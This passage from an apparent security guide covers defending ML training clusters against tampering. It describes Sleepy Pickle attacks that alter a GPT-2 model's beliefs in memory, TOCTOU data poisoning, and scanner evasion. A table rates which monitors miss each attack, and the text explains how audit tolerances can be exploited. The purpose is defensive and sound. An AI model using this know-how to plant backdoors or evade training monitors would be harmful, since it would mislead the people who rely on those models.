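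The slowdown depends heavily on how much data leaves the protected hardware. In the earlier example with eight workers and a 7-billion-parameter model, each worker sends 24.5 GB per step. Encrypting that much data would take about half a second at 50 GB per second, or about two and a half seconds at 10 GB per second. A step that normally takes five seconds would become 10% or 49% longer, assuming that decryption adds no time and the worker does nothing else while encrypting. A slowdown measured on a single GPU would therefore be a poor guide to distributed training. The team should time its own job with the protection on and off, using the full number of machines.

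Physical attacks can defeat confidential computing. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack from 2025 that takes about three minutes. The attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot and compromises the operating system kernel. After that, the customer can no longer trust the protections from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. TEE.fail works with DDR5, the memory that the newest protected processors use, while two attacks published a month earlier worked only with the older DDR4.

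All three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the protections they promise. This is a serious limitation for customers who don't trust their cloud provider, since the provider's staff can touch the servers and control the host's operating system. If the staff obtained the key that signs attestations, they could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the customer's server would send it the decryption keys. Locked racks, cameras and records of who handled the hardware reduce the risk, but the customer has to rely on the provider for them. Customers can also check what the machines did through replay, which recomputes selected training steps.

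| Route | Access required | Defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | A connection to it, plus a password or a firmware flaw | Separate management network, unique passwords, firmware updates | Unknown flaws, and administrators' stolen credentials |
| DMA from a data processing unit | Control of the unit | IOMMU, secure boot, confidential computing | Secure-boot bypasses, and misuse of memory that the unit may access |
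| Rowhammer on a GPU | An ordinary program on a vulnerable GPU | ECC, IOMMU, separate machines for untrusted jobs | One attack on an A6000 defeated both ECC and the IOMMU, and HBM remains uncertain |
| RDMA | Control of a worker, or of traffic between workers | Separate network, cards that encrypt and authenticate traffic | A compromised worker has valid keys |
| Device attached to the memory | Physical access and control of the kernel | Physical security, careful choice of provider | Chipmakers don't promise protection |

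## Why file checks miss changes in memory, and what else to monitor

Access controls sometimes fail, so an operator also needs ways to notice tampering while a model trains. File checks catch many ordinary intruders, but they can't detect a change that exists only in memory.

### Three kinds of file check

File-integrity monitoring starts from a trusted set of files. The monitor computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It later recomputes the hashes and raises an alert if any differ. This works best for files that should stay the same, such as installed packages, login settings and finished datasets.

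Image scanning lists the software packages in a container image, without running it, and compares their versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. Some scanners also search for malware and passwords left in the image by mistake. Scanning doesn't show what the software will do once it is running. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites a test in which scanning alone found only three vulnerabilities. Adding a monitor for unusual behaviour at runtime raised detection to 24 of 28 exploits.

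Model-file scanning looks for code hidden in a model. A static scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and checks which functions they name. A dynamic scanner loads the file in an isolated environment and records what happens. A restricted loader checks the file when the job loads the model, and rejects it if it names any function not on a permitted list.

### A dataset that passes its check

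*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a check that hashes each example together with its label, then combines the hashes step by step into a single fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one label changes the fingerprint. The training program compares the fingerprint with a signed value before loading any data, and stops if they differ.

Suppose the five-person team's nightly job uses this check, but one of the job's packages is malicious:

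1. At 01:00 the job computes the dataset's fingerprint, which matches the signed value.
2. At 01:05 Ray loads the examples into the object store, and a worker converts the first batch to tokens in its own memory.
3. A moment later, the malicious package replaces some of the tokens. The worker copies the batch to the GPU, trains on it and discards it.
4. At 06:00 the file monitor checks the dataset again and finds every file unchanged.

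Both checks gave the right answer, because nobody had touched the files. But the model trained on something else.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which an attacker changes data after a program checks it but before the program uses it. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) addresses a version of the problem in stored data, where someone submits clean files for verification and swaps them before publication. Its remedy is to hash the files again at publication and refuse to publish if anything has changed.

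A training job reads its data in small pieces over days or weeks, so there is no single moment when all the data is used. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore hashes each record when the job reads it. Training jobs usually read records in random order, so the method combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. In a virtual machine protected by confidential computing, it added less than 11% to the time of common operations. The method was designed for low overhead relative to confidential computing, so the slowdown from confidential computing itself is additional.

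This protects against someone who changes the data in storage, even if that person controls the host machine. It doesn't protect against the malicious package, which runs inside the protected machine and alters the batch after the job has hashed it. The team could add another check just before the batch goes to the GPU, but they would first have to produce trusted fingerprints for the tokens, which differ from those of the original text. The package could also disable this check, because both run in the same process.

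Signature checks on model files also miss later changes in memory. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors, describes a tool that checks every part of a model against a signed list before loading. In a test on a full-sized model, the tool accepted the original and identified exactly the six blocks of parameters that the attack had changed. The paper notes that the tool can't detect changes made after the check, or a malicious file that the developer has signed.

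### Sleepy Pickle: a file that changes the model as it loads

In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated Sleepy Pickle, an attack that begins in a file but changes the model only in memory (*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*). The attacker adds a small program to a pickle file containing a normal model. When someone loads the file, Python rebuilds the model and runs the program, which edits the model's parameters or replaces parts of its code.

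The company tested this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. The added program changed a few parameters so that the model would claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, and left its other knowledge intact. The program increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. It also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so an attacker could limit the attack to one region.

The attack edits the model's parameters in memory and leaves the ones stored in the file clean, so, as Trail of Bits writes, a static comparison can't detect the changes. Trail of Bits also writes that the attack leaves no trace on disk, but the malicious program is in the file. If the attacker added it after the developer published the model, the file no longer matches the developer's fingerprint. A static scanner could also find the program, because the original version of the attack stored it as readable Python code.

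However, the malicious program can be in any pickle the job loads, even one that doesn't contain a model, so checking only the main model file isn't enough.

Trail of Bits then built a variant that is harder to find, called Sticky Pickle, which disguises its code, varies the disguise from file to file, and copies itself into each new pickle the victim saves. In a training job, it could spread from checkpoint to checkpoint. Even the simpler version can have a lasting effect on training, because the job saves the edited parameters as ordinary numbers in its next checkpoint. That checkpoint and later ones contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

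### What has changed in scanners and file formats

PyTorch now uses a restricted loader by default. It should reject the original Sleepy Pickle, which needs functions outside the permitted list. But some popular model libraries require users to turn the restriction off, according to Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*. They tested the loader and four open-source scanners on 3,000 malicious files that they had built to avoid detection, and on 3,000 popular models that they took to be harmless:

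| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Static | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits only listed functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches its system calls | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught every malicious file but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so most teams would soon ignore its warnings. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, first wrote that pickle scanners and restricted loaders were ineffective against determined attackers, but in a second post it recommended Fickling to people who can't avoid pickles.

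All of the restricted loader's misses came from one attack method, in which the victim also installs a package that replaces a standard Python component on the loader's permitted list. The loader flagged only 39 of the 1,000 files that used this method. A team that installs only approved packages would block the attack before the model file arrived.

ModelTracer has the best balance in the table, but the result may not apply to Sleepy Pickle. Most of the test programs ran system commands or opened reverse shells, which ModelTracer can observe. A program that only edits the model in its own memory does neither, and one that checks the time zone may stay inactive during the scan. *PickleBall* (2025) had already shown that ModelTracer missed a malicious pickle that wrote to a file, because it didn't flag file writes as suspicious.

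Trail of Bits also recommends the SafeTensors format, which solves more of the problem. A SafeTensors file contains numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions for Python to carry out, so loading it can't start a Sleepy Pickle attack. The file can still contain parameters that someone altered before saving it, and the format doesn't protect parameters once they are in memory.

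### What file checks would have caught in ShadowRay 2.0

File-integrity monitoring would have detected much of the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign. Besides the scheduled tasks, miners and login key described earlier, Lumelsky and Elbaz found new system services, changes to the commands that run when a user logs in, and edits to the file that maps hostnames to addresses. All of these can survive a restart, and few should change on a training machine without an administrator's knowledge.

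Looking for new files would have been more reliable than looking for known malware, since only 28 of 65 antivirus products recognized one of the miners. But a file monitor would have had to cover temporary folders, where the attackers put some of their programs. Many operators exclude these folders because ordinary software constantly changes them. A monitor that checked only once a night would also have let the miners run for hours.

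File checks are much less useful against malicious code inside an authorised training worker, because the code alters the parameters in memory and the changes reach the disk only as part of an ordinary new checkpoint.

### Records of submitted jobs

Monitoring the running system fills some of these gaps. The easiest place to start is the record of submitted jobs, which should include the command, settings, environment variables, code version and submitting account, with any passwords removed. Comparing this record with the approved job would reveal a different dataset folder or a disabled filter, neither of which changes a file. During both ShadowRay campaigns, the attackers' commands were visible in Ray's job history.

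These records show what someone asked the cluster to run, so they miss a malicious package inside an approved job and anything typed into a reverse shell. If users share a token, the records also can't reliably show who submitted a job.

### Tracing processes and system calls

Programs use system calls to ask the operating system's kernel to start other programs, open files and make network connections. On Linux, administrators can observe these calls with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that eBPF programs can run whenever the kernel enters or leaves a chosen function, and can read the function's arguments. Falco, Tracee and Tetragon are open-source security tools built on eBPF.

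Tracing is good at detecting unexpected actions. A worker that loads data and trains a model rarely needs to open a command line, install a scheduled task or read another user's login keys. One program from ShadowRay 2.0 made its system calls directly. Lumelsky and Elbaz say this bypasses many security products that watch a standard software library. Monitoring inside the kernel would still record these calls.

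A process usually has to make a system call to edit another process's memory. Falco's and Tracee's attack signatures both cover ptrace, the system call that debuggers use to do this. But a process can change its own memory without a system call, so the malicious package in the example could alter every batch without producing an unusual event. A process that already has access to the object store's shared memory could do the same to the batches there.

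General-purpose tracing also misses much of what is specific to AI training. *eACGM* (2025) notes that existing eBPF tools don't capture GPU use, events inside the training framework or communication between workers. These tools also don't show whether the numbers in GPU memory are correct. *GoLeash* (2025) points out that current runtime tools set rules for a whole process or container, so they can't tell one software package from another inside the same program. A malicious package can therefore use any permission that the training job has. *KubeFence* (2025) makes the same point about attackers who abuse an application's existing privileges.

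The check-before-use problem affects the tracing itself. A program often passes the kernel a pointer to the place in memory where a filename is stored, so an attacker can show the monitor a harmless filename and change it before the kernel reads it. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) found that over 70% of the system calls in Falco's and Tracee's attack signatures accept a pointer to memory that the program can change, and that about half accept one that refers to a file. The ptrace system call accepts neither kind of pointer. Attaching the monitor to Linux's security checks avoids most of the problem, because the kernel has already copied the arguments when those checks run.

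This placement also adds little processor time. When Houssel and colleagues used it to trace a single container, processor time rose by 0.69% for a web server, 0.45% for a program that repeatedly started processes, and 7.89% for one that wrote 50,000 files. The increase for a training job that reads a few large files is probably closer to the lower figures, but a team should measure it on its own job.

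Blocking suspicious actions takes more work than recording them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured a monitor that added 240 to 432 nanoseconds to opening and closing a file, an increase of 18% to 33%. Even for a worker that opened 1,000 files a second, this would add less than half a millisecond of processor time per second.

Lost records may be a bigger problem than speed. Houssel and colleagues tested four systems that turn system events into a graph, and all four lost more than 90% of events in most tests. A fifth system, eAudit, wrote a plain list of events instead and lost none, with an overhead of 5.9% in the web server test and 12% in the file test. Widely used monitoring tools also lost a considerable share of events when they recorded many kinds of system call. An operator should therefore record a small set of important events and check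 that none are missing.

There is less evidence on how well tracing detects attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared system-call traces with the application's own records, such as the agent's messages, across 4,047 sessions in which AI agents used software tools. Each source missed attacks that the other revealed, and combining them generally worked better than either alone. Typical malicious sessions looked much like typical harmless ones, and the differences were mostly in the extreme values. The study covered agents rather than training jobs, so its detection rates don't carry over, but the result supports keeping job records alongside traces.

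Oligo says its own product detects unexpected system calls inside Ray and links them to the function responsible. That would address the problem of telling packages apart. Oligo's evidence is a set of screenshots, and it reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or overhead figures.

### Network connections

A record of network connections shows which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent. It can reveal reverse shells, connections to mining pools, and stolen data leaving the cluster. The ShadowRay 2.0 miners used encrypted connections on port 443, as ordinary secure websites do, so an alert for any destination outside the cluster's permitted list would have detected them, while a check for unusual ports would not.

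An attacker who connects only to permitted destinations is much harder to notice, and editing memory requires no network connection. Monitoring software on the host also misses the contents of RDMA transfers between workers.

### GPU counters

Nvidia's GPUs report their power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and several other measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these measurements, read once a second, to tell training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine GPU models, and taking the readings didn't measurably slow the work.

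They wanted to detect secret training, whereas a cluster operator wants to detect anything other than the expected training. For this purpose, the important error is mistaking real training for something else, which happened about 1.1% of the time. If that rate applied to every 30-second period on eight GPUs, the team would get about 250 false alarms a day:

8 × 2,880 × 0.011 ≈ 253

Waiting for several suspicious periods in a row would reduce this number, as would training the classifier on the team's own GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari's training data included runs from the GPU model they were testing, the classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs.

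*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) shows why monitoring one GPU counter isn't enough. On an Nvidia L40S, a training workload and a Rowhammer attack both showed 100% utilization, but training used 349 watts and the attack used 237. When a program imitated a cryptocurrency miner, the reported utilization didn't match the GPU's clock speed. The tests used one GPU with nothing else running on it, so the differences may be less clear on a busy cluster.

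The GPU's own counters can also expose work that Ray's dashboard misses, such as the miners suspected in ShadowRay 2.0. But they measure activity such as power use, which is about the same whether the GPU trains on poisoned or clean data. An intruder with root access could also falsify the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes the counters' dependence on software under the operator's control as their main weakness, and instead measures current with an external probe. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

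A more detailed method checks the individual programs that run on the GPU. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares each program's physical side effects with a trusted pattern. It detected four types of attack, at rates of up to 100%. The version with a 4.6% slowdown needs extra hardware in the chip, so operators can't install it on their existing GPUs.

### Training metrics

Most teams already record the loss, gradient size, time per step and accuracy on test examples. These metrics can reveal crude tampering, such as the data reordering that ruined image classifiers or a false gradient more than 100 times the normal size. Recording each worker's gradient size separately helps, because a cluster-wide average can hide one worker's unusual gradient.

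A well-made backdoor, such as one planted through the loss function, may have no noticeable effect on training metrics except the time per step. If malicious code controls the worker, it can also report false metrics. *SciCheck* (2026) concludes that training statistics alone can't show that the submitted run really took place, and adds replay of selected steps.

### Protecting the monitors from intruders

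An intruder with root access can usually stop a monitor on the same machine, delete its records or feed it false data. Each machine should therefore send its records immediately to a separate server, using an account that can add records but not change or delete them. This preserves evidence from before the intruder gained control, but later records may be false.

The server should raise an alert if a machine stops reporting. It should also compare readings that an intruder would have to falsify separately. For example, if a worker reports that it is idle while the power supply in its rack shows a heavy load, someone should investigate.

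### Five attacks against six monitors

The marks below are judgements based on how each attack works, since no published test covers all these combinations. They assume that the operator has set up alerts and that the monitors are still running.

| Attack | File checks | Job records | Process tracing | Network records | GPU counters | Training metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner submitted as a Ray job | Likely: it often installs new files | Likely: the command is unfamiliar | Likely: a new program starts | Likely: it contacts a mining pool | Possible: it may use only the CPU | Possible: it may slow the steps |
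| Job pointed at a different dataset folder | Unlikely: no file changes | Likely: the settings differ | Possible: a rule must name the right folder | Unlikely: the storage service may be the same | Unlikely: the computation is the same | Possible: different data may change the loss |
| Sleepy Pickle in a pretrained model | Possible: the file may fail a fingerprint check or scan | Unlikely: the job is approved | Unlikely: it edits its own process | Unlikely: it needs no connection | Unlikely: the edit is brief | Unlikely: the edit affects few answers |
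| Intruder with root edits a worker's memory | Unlikely: the edit changes no file | Unlikely: the edit needs no new job | Possible: it usually needs a visible system call, but root can hide it | Possible: the intruder's own connection may show | Unlikely: GPU activity barely changes | Possible: a crude edit raises the loss |
| Malicious package replaces the loss function | Possible: the package may differ from the approved one | Unlikely: the job is approved | Unlikely: it makes ordinary system calls | Unlikely: it needs no connection | Possible: extra computation may show | Possible: steps may be slower |

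Sleepy Pickle and the malicious package are the hardest to detect once they are running. The best time to stop them is earlier, when the team decides which packages and model files the job may load.

### A minimum set of alerts and how to test them

An alert that nobody has tested may not work. King and colleagues ran their simulated attacks with fake credentials, network addresses reserved for testing, and servers that accepted connections only from the same machine. A cluster team can test its alerts with the same precautions. It should also use a spare machine or a short training run whose results it will throw away, and tell colleagues beforehand.

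| Alert | Safe test |
|---|---|
| A job's command, settings or code differ from the approved version | Submit a job that prints a phrase and exits |
| A training process starts a command line or another unexpected program | Have a test job start a command line that prints a phrase |
| One process opens another's memory | Attach a debugger to a dummy process |
| A machine contacts an unapproved destination | Try to connect to an address reserved for testing |
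| Login keys, scheduled tasks, services or installed packages change | Add a scheduled task that does nothing, then remove it |
| A GPU is busy without a matching job, or reports a memory error it can't repair | Run a short calculation on an idle GPU, and send the alert system a simulated error report |
| A worker's step time or gradient size is far outside its normal range | In a throwaway run, delay one worker and multiply its gradient by 100 for one step |
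| A monitor stops sending records | Stop the monitor on one machine |

For each test, the team should note whether the alert arrived, how long it took and who responded. While the cluster is busy, the team should also generate a known number of harmless events, such as 10,000 file openings, and count how many reach the server. If only 9,000 arrive, the monitor is losing 10% of its records and should track fewer types of event.

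The team should also test one change that it expects the alerts to miss. In a throwaway run, a test function can change a single token in a loaded batch. The dataset's fingerprint will still match, and probably none of the eight alerts will appear. The team can repeat this test whenever it adds a new check.

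## Checking that a run computed what it should have

The monitors described so far are unlikely to detect a single changed token in a batch. Repeating the training step on another machine would reveal the change if the job recorded the step's inputs and outputs. It can also reveal altered loss functions, false gradients and edits to the parameters.

Suppose the job records a fingerprint of the parameters and optimizer state after every step. If another machine repeats every step and always gets the recorded fingerprint, the final model must be the one that the recorded data, code and settings produce. If an attacker tampered with the calculation, at least one step must therefore give a different fingerprint when repeated. The auditor has to find such a step without repeating the whole run.

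### What to record

| Record | When to make it | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the stored dataset | When the team approves the data | Edit the files before the run |
| Fingerprint of each batch | When a worker uses the batch | Change examples after the job loads them |
| Code, package versions and container image | At the start and at every restart | Run altered code, then restore the original |
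| Settings and starting model | At the start and at every restart | Disable a filter or start from another model |
| Random seeds and position in the dataset | At the start and at every checkpoint | Choose the order of examples or the dropped values and blame chance |
| Fingerprint of the parameters and optimizer state | After every step, or at least at every checkpoint | Edit the model between steps |

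*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking whether an outside provider has fine-tuned a model as agreed. In tests, an attacker could swap the base model unnoticed if the records left out a fingerprint of the settings, and could train on unapproved data if they left out the fingerprint of each batch.

The batch fingerprints help detect the malicious package that changed tokens after the nightly job had checked its dataset. An auditor who has the clean dataset and the seeds can work out which tokens a step should have used and compute their fingerprint. If the package changes the tokens before the job takes the fingerprint, the recorded fingerprint won't match the auditor's. If it changes them afterwards, or falsifies the fingerprint, the fingerprints match even though the model trained on different tokens. Repeating the step with the correct batch then gives a different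 model from the one the run produced.

This works only if the auditor can reconstruct the order of the examples. With ordinary data loaders, the order often depends on the number of workers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how they avoided this dependence when training a language model that outsiders could check. Their software uses the seed to put all the documents into one sequence, then cuts it into numbered pieces of equal length before distributing them to the workers, so a single machine can later reconstruct every batch.

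A seed alone doesn't guarantee the same random numbers, because different chips use different generators. Donaghy and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, which gives the same result on any chip.

The job should send these records to the protected server that stores the monitoring logs. ReplayAudit also links each step's record to the one before, so changing an old record would change the fingerprint of the whole chain.

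Recording can be slow when the training state is large. Donaghy and colleagues fingerprinted the batches, parameters, optimizer state and gradients at every step. This took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, mainly because the software copied the data out of GPU memory first. Fingerprinting the state added less than 1% for Xia and colleagues, who had much less to record because they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

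### What a valid signature proves

To sign a model, the developer computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that they have received the same files. The developer can sign a provenance record in the same way, which describes how they made the model, including the data, code and settings.

Systems from 2026 extend this to the training run itself. In ReplayAudit's design, the signed record made before training contains the settings and a dataset fingerprint. The provider seals the records of all steps at the end. Donaghy and colleagues released their dataset, code, intermediate checkpoints and step-by-step fingerprints along with the finished model.

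A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the signing. If an intruder edits a model in memory and the training job then signs the checkpoint, the signature is valid. The signed list of data and code is also accurate, but running that code on that data would have produced a different model. A signature also doesn't show that the dataset was free of poison or that nobody had stolen the signing key.

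The training job should not hold the key that signs its checkpoints. The team can keep that key on a separate machine and sign a checkpoint only after checking the run that produced it.

### How to replay a step

1. The log server closes the records for the run, or for a block of steps, so that nobody can change them.
2. The auditor chooses steps at random. If the attacker knew the choice beforehand, they could leave those steps alone.
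3. The auditor loads the last checkpoint before each chosen step and compares it with its recorded fingerprint. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state, the position in the dataset and the state of the random number generators.
4. The auditor rebuilds the batches from the approved dataset and compares their fingerprints with the recorded ones.
5. The auditor runs the steps on a machine that the cluster's users can't reach, with a separately built copy of the approved code.
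6. The auditor compares the new parameters and optimizer state with the recorded fingerprints.

The separate copy of the code is essential because if the auditor installs the same malicious package as the training job, the replay will repeat the tampering and match the original run. The replay will also match if the approved dataset is poisoned. Xia and colleagues say their system cannot detect harmful data that the provider has properly recorded.

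Researchers tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. Before training, they planted a false loss report, a false report of the size of an update, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. It rejected the eighth because the recorded update size was zero and the replay produced about 0.085, and it stopped there. Separate checks also detected the other two altered steps. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

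One machine can replay a training step that many machines computed together. It calculates each worker's gradient in turn, adds the gradients in the order the cluster used, and updates the model once. Donaghy and colleagues' audit software does this for a run on 48 GPUs.

A restart also provides a replay with little extra computation, because the job has to repeat the steps since its last checkpoint anyway. Donaghy and colleagues compared the fingerprints of the repeated steps with the earlier ones in their seven-segment run. On a large cluster that fails every few hours, this comparison could reveal an in-memory edit that the crash would otherwise have erased. However, it would miss malicious code that affected both attempts.

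### Why honest results differ

A replay can give a slightly different result even when nobody has tampered with the run. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, for example:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs split it differently, so their results can differ. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. How the machines are connected can also affect the order in which an all-reduce adds gradients.

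*Hawkeye* (2026) notes that Nvidia has published few details of how its GPUs round and add numbers in matrix multiplications. It also warns that small differences can accumulate over a run and produce a model with different parameters and predictions.

An auditor can allow for this by accepting small differences. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the usual rule:

distance(recorded state, replayed state) ≤ ε

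where ε is the tolerance. An attacker can exploit whatever room it leaves. Suppose the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.001 in a parameter. An attacker who adds 0.001 at every step could move the parameter by 1 over 1,000 steps, if training doesn't push it back. Each replay starts from the recorded state, which already includes the earlier shifts, so every step passes.

*TAO* (2025) leaves attackers less room to tamper by setting a separate limit for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, based on how much honest results vary. This lets the model run at normal speed on different hardware, but an attacker can still make changes within the limits.

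Xia and colleagues instead require an exact match, which is possible if the auditor uses the same type of GPU and software as the original run and turns on settings that fix the order of operations. They replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result was identical. The method, including the recording, slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text.

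Getting an exact match across different hardware takes more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues used a library called RepOps, which performs every operation in the same order on CPUs and on Nvidia's and Apple's GPUs. Their training ran about five times slower than an optimized PyTorch version. A team that owns its cluster can usually replay on the same type of GPU, so it has little reason to accept the slowdown. The team would still have to fix the order in which its all-reduce adds the gradients.

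### The odds of finding an altered step

Suppose the auditor replays each step with a probability of 1%, and the attacker altered k steps. The auditor misses each altered step with a probability of 0.99, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

| Altered steps | Chance if 1% of steps are replayed | Chance if 10% are replayed | Share to replay for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
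| 4 | 4% | 34% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 21% |
| 250 | 92% | Almost 100% | 0.9% |

Random replay is good at detecting attacks that span many steps but poor at detecting short ones. Replaying 1% of steps would probably catch an attacker who added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps. But Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor with four batches of only poisoned examples, and the same replay would miss that 96% of the time. It would miss a single edit to the parameters 99% of the time.

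The formula assumes that the auditor chooses each step independently and that the attacker can't predict the choice. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every altered step, which requires reliable records, clean code and, in practice, an exact comparison.

The number k counts only steps that were computed incorrectly. If an attacker edits the parameters once and the cluster computes the next 10,000 steps correctly from the altered model, k is 1. Xia and colleagues make the same distinction, and note that starting the replay from an earlier checkpoint can improve the odds of detection, because the replay also covers the steps in between.

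These extra steps can greatly increase the computation a replay needs. If the job saved its state after every step, replaying 1% of the steps would take about 1% of the original computation. But the parameters and optimizer state of Donaghy and colleagues' model take up about 16 GB, so saving them at all 80,957 steps would take about 1.3 million GB. They instead released a checkpoint every 100 steps, which takes about 13,000 GB. Checking a randomly chosen step then requires replaying about 50 steps on average. Checking 1% of the steps separately would take about half as much computation as the whole run, or 37% if the auditor replayed no step more than once.

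The auditor could instead replay a random 1% of the 100-step intervals in full, which would require about 1% of the original computation. For a run like Donaghy and colleagues', this would take about five hours on the original 48 GPUs or nine days on one. But the chance of detection would then depend on how many intervals contain altered steps. An attacker who altered 250 consecutive steps would affect only three or four intervals, and the chance would fall from 92% to 3–4%.

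Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by replaying more of the steps with unusual losses or update sizes. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the most unusual 15% of steps included nine of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two cases of falsified learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues also chose the number of replays using knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An attacker planting a backdoor would try to make the altered steps look ordinary, so choosing steps to replay purely at random is the safer default.

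### Proof-of-learning and its successors

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version of this method, partly so that a developer could prove ownership of a model by showing the work that went into it. The developer keeps a log of intermediate parameters, the data used to reach them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier repeats the parts of the run that changed the parameters most and accepts small differences from the logged results.

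An attacker can exploit both choices by keeping each change small. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) lists four ways to cheat: reproducing the original log, creating a different log for the same model, creating a log for a slightly different model, and creating an invalid log that still passes. The last matters most for a compromised cluster because it could hide the attacker's changes.

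Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found ways to forge logs that took less computation and worked across different verification settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how models learn. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* responds by assuming that cheaters want to save money and making cheating unprofitable. This doesn't help against an intruder who wants to plant a backdoor and is using someone else's GPUs.

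Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid relying on a single log. The client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their final models have the same fingerprint, the client accepts the result. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. The providers send fingerprints of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
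2. They repeat that part of the run with more frequent checkpoints until the referee has found the first step on which they disagree.
3. They send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of each operation within the step, and the referee finds the first difference.
4. The referee repeats at most that one operation and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

If each provider divides the disputed part of the run into 20 segments at every stage, it has to repeat only about 5% of the training. The referee reaches the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. But if both providers install the same malicious package, their models match and no dispute begins.

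Verde requires an exact match, so Arun and colleagues developed RepOps to produce one. Their 2025 version worked only on a single GPU. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later extended it to many machines.

| System | Largest model tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters for full training, 8 billion for LoRA | At least two runs, each 67% slower for the 1-billion model and 126% slower for the 8-billion model on A100 GPUs |
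| OPEN-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens | About five times slower than optimized PyTorch, plus fingerprints and replay |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone, all with LoRA | 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus replay |

Verde's two runs therefore use at least 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Srivastava and colleagues, which calculates at higher precision and records how it rounded some of the results. It slowed the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 20% to 40% and produced 18 MB of rounding records per step.

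Cryptographic proofs could show that a provider did the calculation correctly without anyone repeating it. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

Donaghy and colleagues write that their method guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared, but this is true only once auditors have checked every step. Volunteers would have to divide up the steps, because if each chose one at random, it would take about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957. The auditors also have to trust RepOps, which the paper calls proprietary.

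### Averages that resist outliers

Replay finds tampering after it has happened, whereas robust averaging tries to limit its effect during the run. In the earlier example, one malicious worker among four sent −7.0 to bring the mean gradient down to −1.0. The median is much less sensitive to the false value. In order, the gradients are −7.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the median is halfway between the middle two:

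(0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9

This is close to the honest mean of 1.0, and the attacker could have sent −7,000 without changing it.

The median treats each parameter separately. Krum, another robust rule, compares whole gradients and selects the one closest to its neighbours. If there are n workers and at most f of them are malicious, each gradient g_i gets the score

score(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to g_i. The cluster uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

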